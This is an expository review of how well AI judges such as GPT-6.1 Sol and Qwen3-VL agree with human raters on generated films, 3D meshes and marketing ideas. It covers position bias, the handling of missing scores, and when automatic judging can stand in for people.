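The edited films also show that a judge can agree with people on most films and still fail every test of one kind of damage. Given only the middle frame of each film, Sol matched people's verdicts 91.1% of the time. But in the ten pairs where the damaged film reversed the order of events, it never both accepted the original and rejected the damaged version. Given eight frames, it got all ten pairs right, though its overall agreement with people rose only to 92.7%.

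### Missing films and missing scores

Zhu and colleagues also ran VBench's full set of prompts, which called for 6,220 films from each system. H3 produced them all, but Astra failed to produce 391, mostly because of faulty code or rendering that took too long. The table shows how the totals change depending on how missing films are treated.

| System | Missing films count as zero | Missing films left out |
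|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 80.51 | 80.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.62 | 80.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.25 | 83.36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 77.21 | 83.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.66 | 78.00 |

H3 ranks first under one rule and fourth under the other. VBench's scores on coded films contain errors, so neither column reliably shows which system makes better films.

An automatic judge can also fail to score a clip. VBench can score colour only after it detects the object named in the prompt, and it failed to detect the object in 66 of Opus 5.5's 423 colour clips. Opus averages 89.31 for colour if those clips are left out and 75.38 if they count as zero. People checked 15 skipped coded clips and found the right object in all of them, so counting those as zero would penalise the model for the detector's mistakes.

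### Right about models, wrong about pairs

Some automatic scores agree very well with people's judgments. In *3DCodeBench*, 12 models wrote code for 212 kinds of object, and the public cast about 3,100 votes on the results. Each model's average similarity to the reference objects, measured with the SigLIP-2 encoder, had a correlation of 0.964 with its human rating.

The similarity scores put 60 of the 66 possible pairs of the 12 models in the same order as people did, reversed five and tied one. The five reversed pairs were at most 33 rating points apart, a gap at which the higher-rated model wins about 55% of votes. Each model had only about 500 votes, so its rating is uncertain by about 30 points either way, and the order based on votes may be the wrong one for those five pairs.

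This success has two limits. The benchmark has a reference object for every prompt, and most creative tasks have none. The votes cover only code that ran. People rated Gemini 3.5 Flash 1,119 and Claude Opus 4.7 only 1,006, but Opus's code ran 91% of the time and Gemini's 46%.

*MindView* (2026) tests how well image models can show a room from a new viewpoint. Three experts and an AI judge, Qwen3-VL, rated four models on 210 examples for content, layout and picture quality. The experts and the AI judge agreed on the ranking of the models for each criterion, but the AI judge gave every model lower scores than the experts did for content and layout, and higher scores for picture quality.

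Expert scores for content varied widely across the four models, from 45.5 to 68.4. On the full benchmark, some models differ by less than half a point, and the test gives little evidence of whether the AI judge ranks such close models correctly. The three experts were also co-authors of the paper. As in *3DCodeBench*, each task had a right answer, here a real photograph from the requested viewpoint.

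A judge can rank models well and still be wrong about many individual outputs. Suppose that a judge picks the better of two films only 65% of the time, and that model A's film is better than model B's on 70% of prompts. The judge then picks A's film on this share of prompts:

0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.56

Over 201 prompts, A will come out ahead about 96% of the time, even though the judge is wrong about one film in three. If A's film is better on only 52% of prompts, the judge picks it on 50.6% on average, and A comes out ahead just 57% of the time.

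The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random and so cancel out over many prompts. VBench's rejections of simple drawings affected Opus more than Astra, so adding prompts would only make the wrong result look more certain. An evaluator should therefore check how many errors a judge makes and whether it makes each kind equally often for each model.

### Two protocols for 3D meshes

Two papers from June 2026 describe how to compare 3D meshes with AI judges alone. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality*, used photos of 60 objects. Two generators made a mesh from each photo, and the researchers damaged a copy of each mesh by deleting some of its surface. They rendered every mesh from 24 angles and had a judge compare them in pairs.

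About 26% of the verdicts changed when the two meshes swapped places, and the researchers discarded those pairs. On 120 of the remaining pairs, two judges from different companies agreed 83% of the time. Chance agreement was 51%, so κ was about 0.66, which researchers usually call substantial. The discarded pairs were probably the hardest, so the judges would agree less often on a complete set.

The researchers then tested scores that take less computation against one of the judges. A score for the soundness of a mesh, such as whether its surface has holes, agreed with the judge on 62% of pairs. A similarity measure that compared rendered views using an encoder called CLIP agreed on 48%, no better than guessing. The soundness score agreed on 91% of pairs of intact meshes from the two generators, which differed visibly, but on 53% of pairs with an intact mesh from one generator and a damaged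 mesh from the other. This fits the example above, in which large differences are easier to rank than small ones.

No person checked any of these verdicts. Two judges that agree can miss the same flaws, particularly if they look at the same pictures. For one generator, Stable Fast 3D, the judge picked the intact mesh over its damaged copy only 40% of the time. The generator makes open shells, and the researchers think the missing surface was hard to see in the small pictures.

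*Judging to Improve* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) used such judges to train a generator and found more faults. A judge that got seven pictures at once always answered by position, so every verdict flipped when the order changed. Giving the judge a single picture of each mesh fixed this. Gaussian splats hid holes that normal maps revealed. Without the original photo, the judge could also reward a clean mesh of the wrong shape.

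A high flip rate can mean that two outputs are too close in quality to separate, as well as that the judge is poor. In the paper, when both meshes came from the same generator and the same photo, reversing their order changed 15 of 16 verdicts. The meshes were nearly identical in quality, so the judge had only position to go on.

The paper reports that its judge picked the better mesh in 83% to 100% of cases when there was a clear difference, but one of its tables shows 50% for meshes made from moderately damaged photos. Each figure is based on about eight objects, and again no human raters took part.

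### Marketing ideas

In *Creativity Benchmark*, three AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) compared the same 11,012 pairs of marketing ideas as the 678 professionals. Each judge used three sets of instructions: one written with agency strategists, one that rewarded surprise and one adapted from a creative writing test. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and if a judge's verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

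The table shows how closely each judge's ranking of the 16 models matched the professionals', as a range over the three sets of instructions.

| Request | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign ideas | 0.238 to 0.482 | 0.326 to 0.432 | 0.241 to 0.321 |
| Wild ideas | 0.597 to 0.629 | 0.409 to 0.565 | 0.265 to 0.338 |
| Insights about people or culture | 0.309 to 0.329 | 0.168 to 0.521 | 0.041 to 0.144 |

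The median of the 27 correlations is 0.33. With 16 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.5 to be statistically significant, and only five of them are. Changing the instructions raised GPT-4o's correlation for insights from 0.168 to 0.521, so an evaluator could choose wording that made the judge look good.

The paper concludes that AI judges can't replace professionals, but noise in the human ranking must explain some of the poor match. For each kind of request, a model appeared in about 460 comparisons, so its win rate was uncertain by almost five points either way. Even across all requests, the best model would beat the worst only about 61% of the time. A second panel of professionals might not have matched the first panel's ranking well either. The researchers didn't report how often the AI judges agreed with professionals on individual pairs, which would have been a fairer test.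 The AI judges are also old models by now.

The researchers also gave the 16 models tasks based on standard creativity tests, such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube. AI judges scored the answers for qualities such as originality and detail. The rank correlations between these scores and the professionals' ranking ranged from −0.099 to 0.328. Several scores barely separated the models. For example, nearly all the models got full marks for the number of ideas on one task. A model's score on a general creativity test therefore poorly predicts whether professionals will like its campaigns.

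### When to use an automatic judge

An automatic judge can replace people when the question has a definite answer and the judge has passed a test on the same kind of output. It should agree with a panel of people about as often as one member agrees with the rest, detect outputs that have been deliberately damaged, and make similar errors for every model. A judge that is right only about two-thirds of the time can still rank models that differ widely in quality, if its errors are random and there are a few hundred prompts.

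Few automatic judges have passed such a test. GPT-6.1 Sol matched people's verdicts on 95.4% of the coded films in *CodingVBench*, but it accepted eight of the nine films that people had rejected.

Sol is already useful for the more modest job of screening. People failed 32 of H3's 120 films. Sol rejected 20 of those and only three of the films that people had accepted. If people watched only the films that Sol passed, about one in eight would be a failure, instead of more than one in four. Evaluators could also accept a judge's verdict on pairs with a large score gap and send people the pairs where the gap is small or the verdict changes when the order is swapped.

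An automatic judge should not decide a ranking on its own when the models are close and the question is a matter of taste, as with the marketing ideas. It also should not judge a kind of output nobody has tested it on, or a fault it can't detect, such as late sound. If one of the models being compared comes from the judge's own model family, the evaluator needs human votes on at least the comparisons that include that model.

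Any of these decisions can become outdated, because new models make different mistakes. Evaluators should therefore repeat the human check with each new generation of models. Two samples of 200 pairs, one from before the new models and one from after, are enough to detect a fall in agreement of about 12 percentage points.
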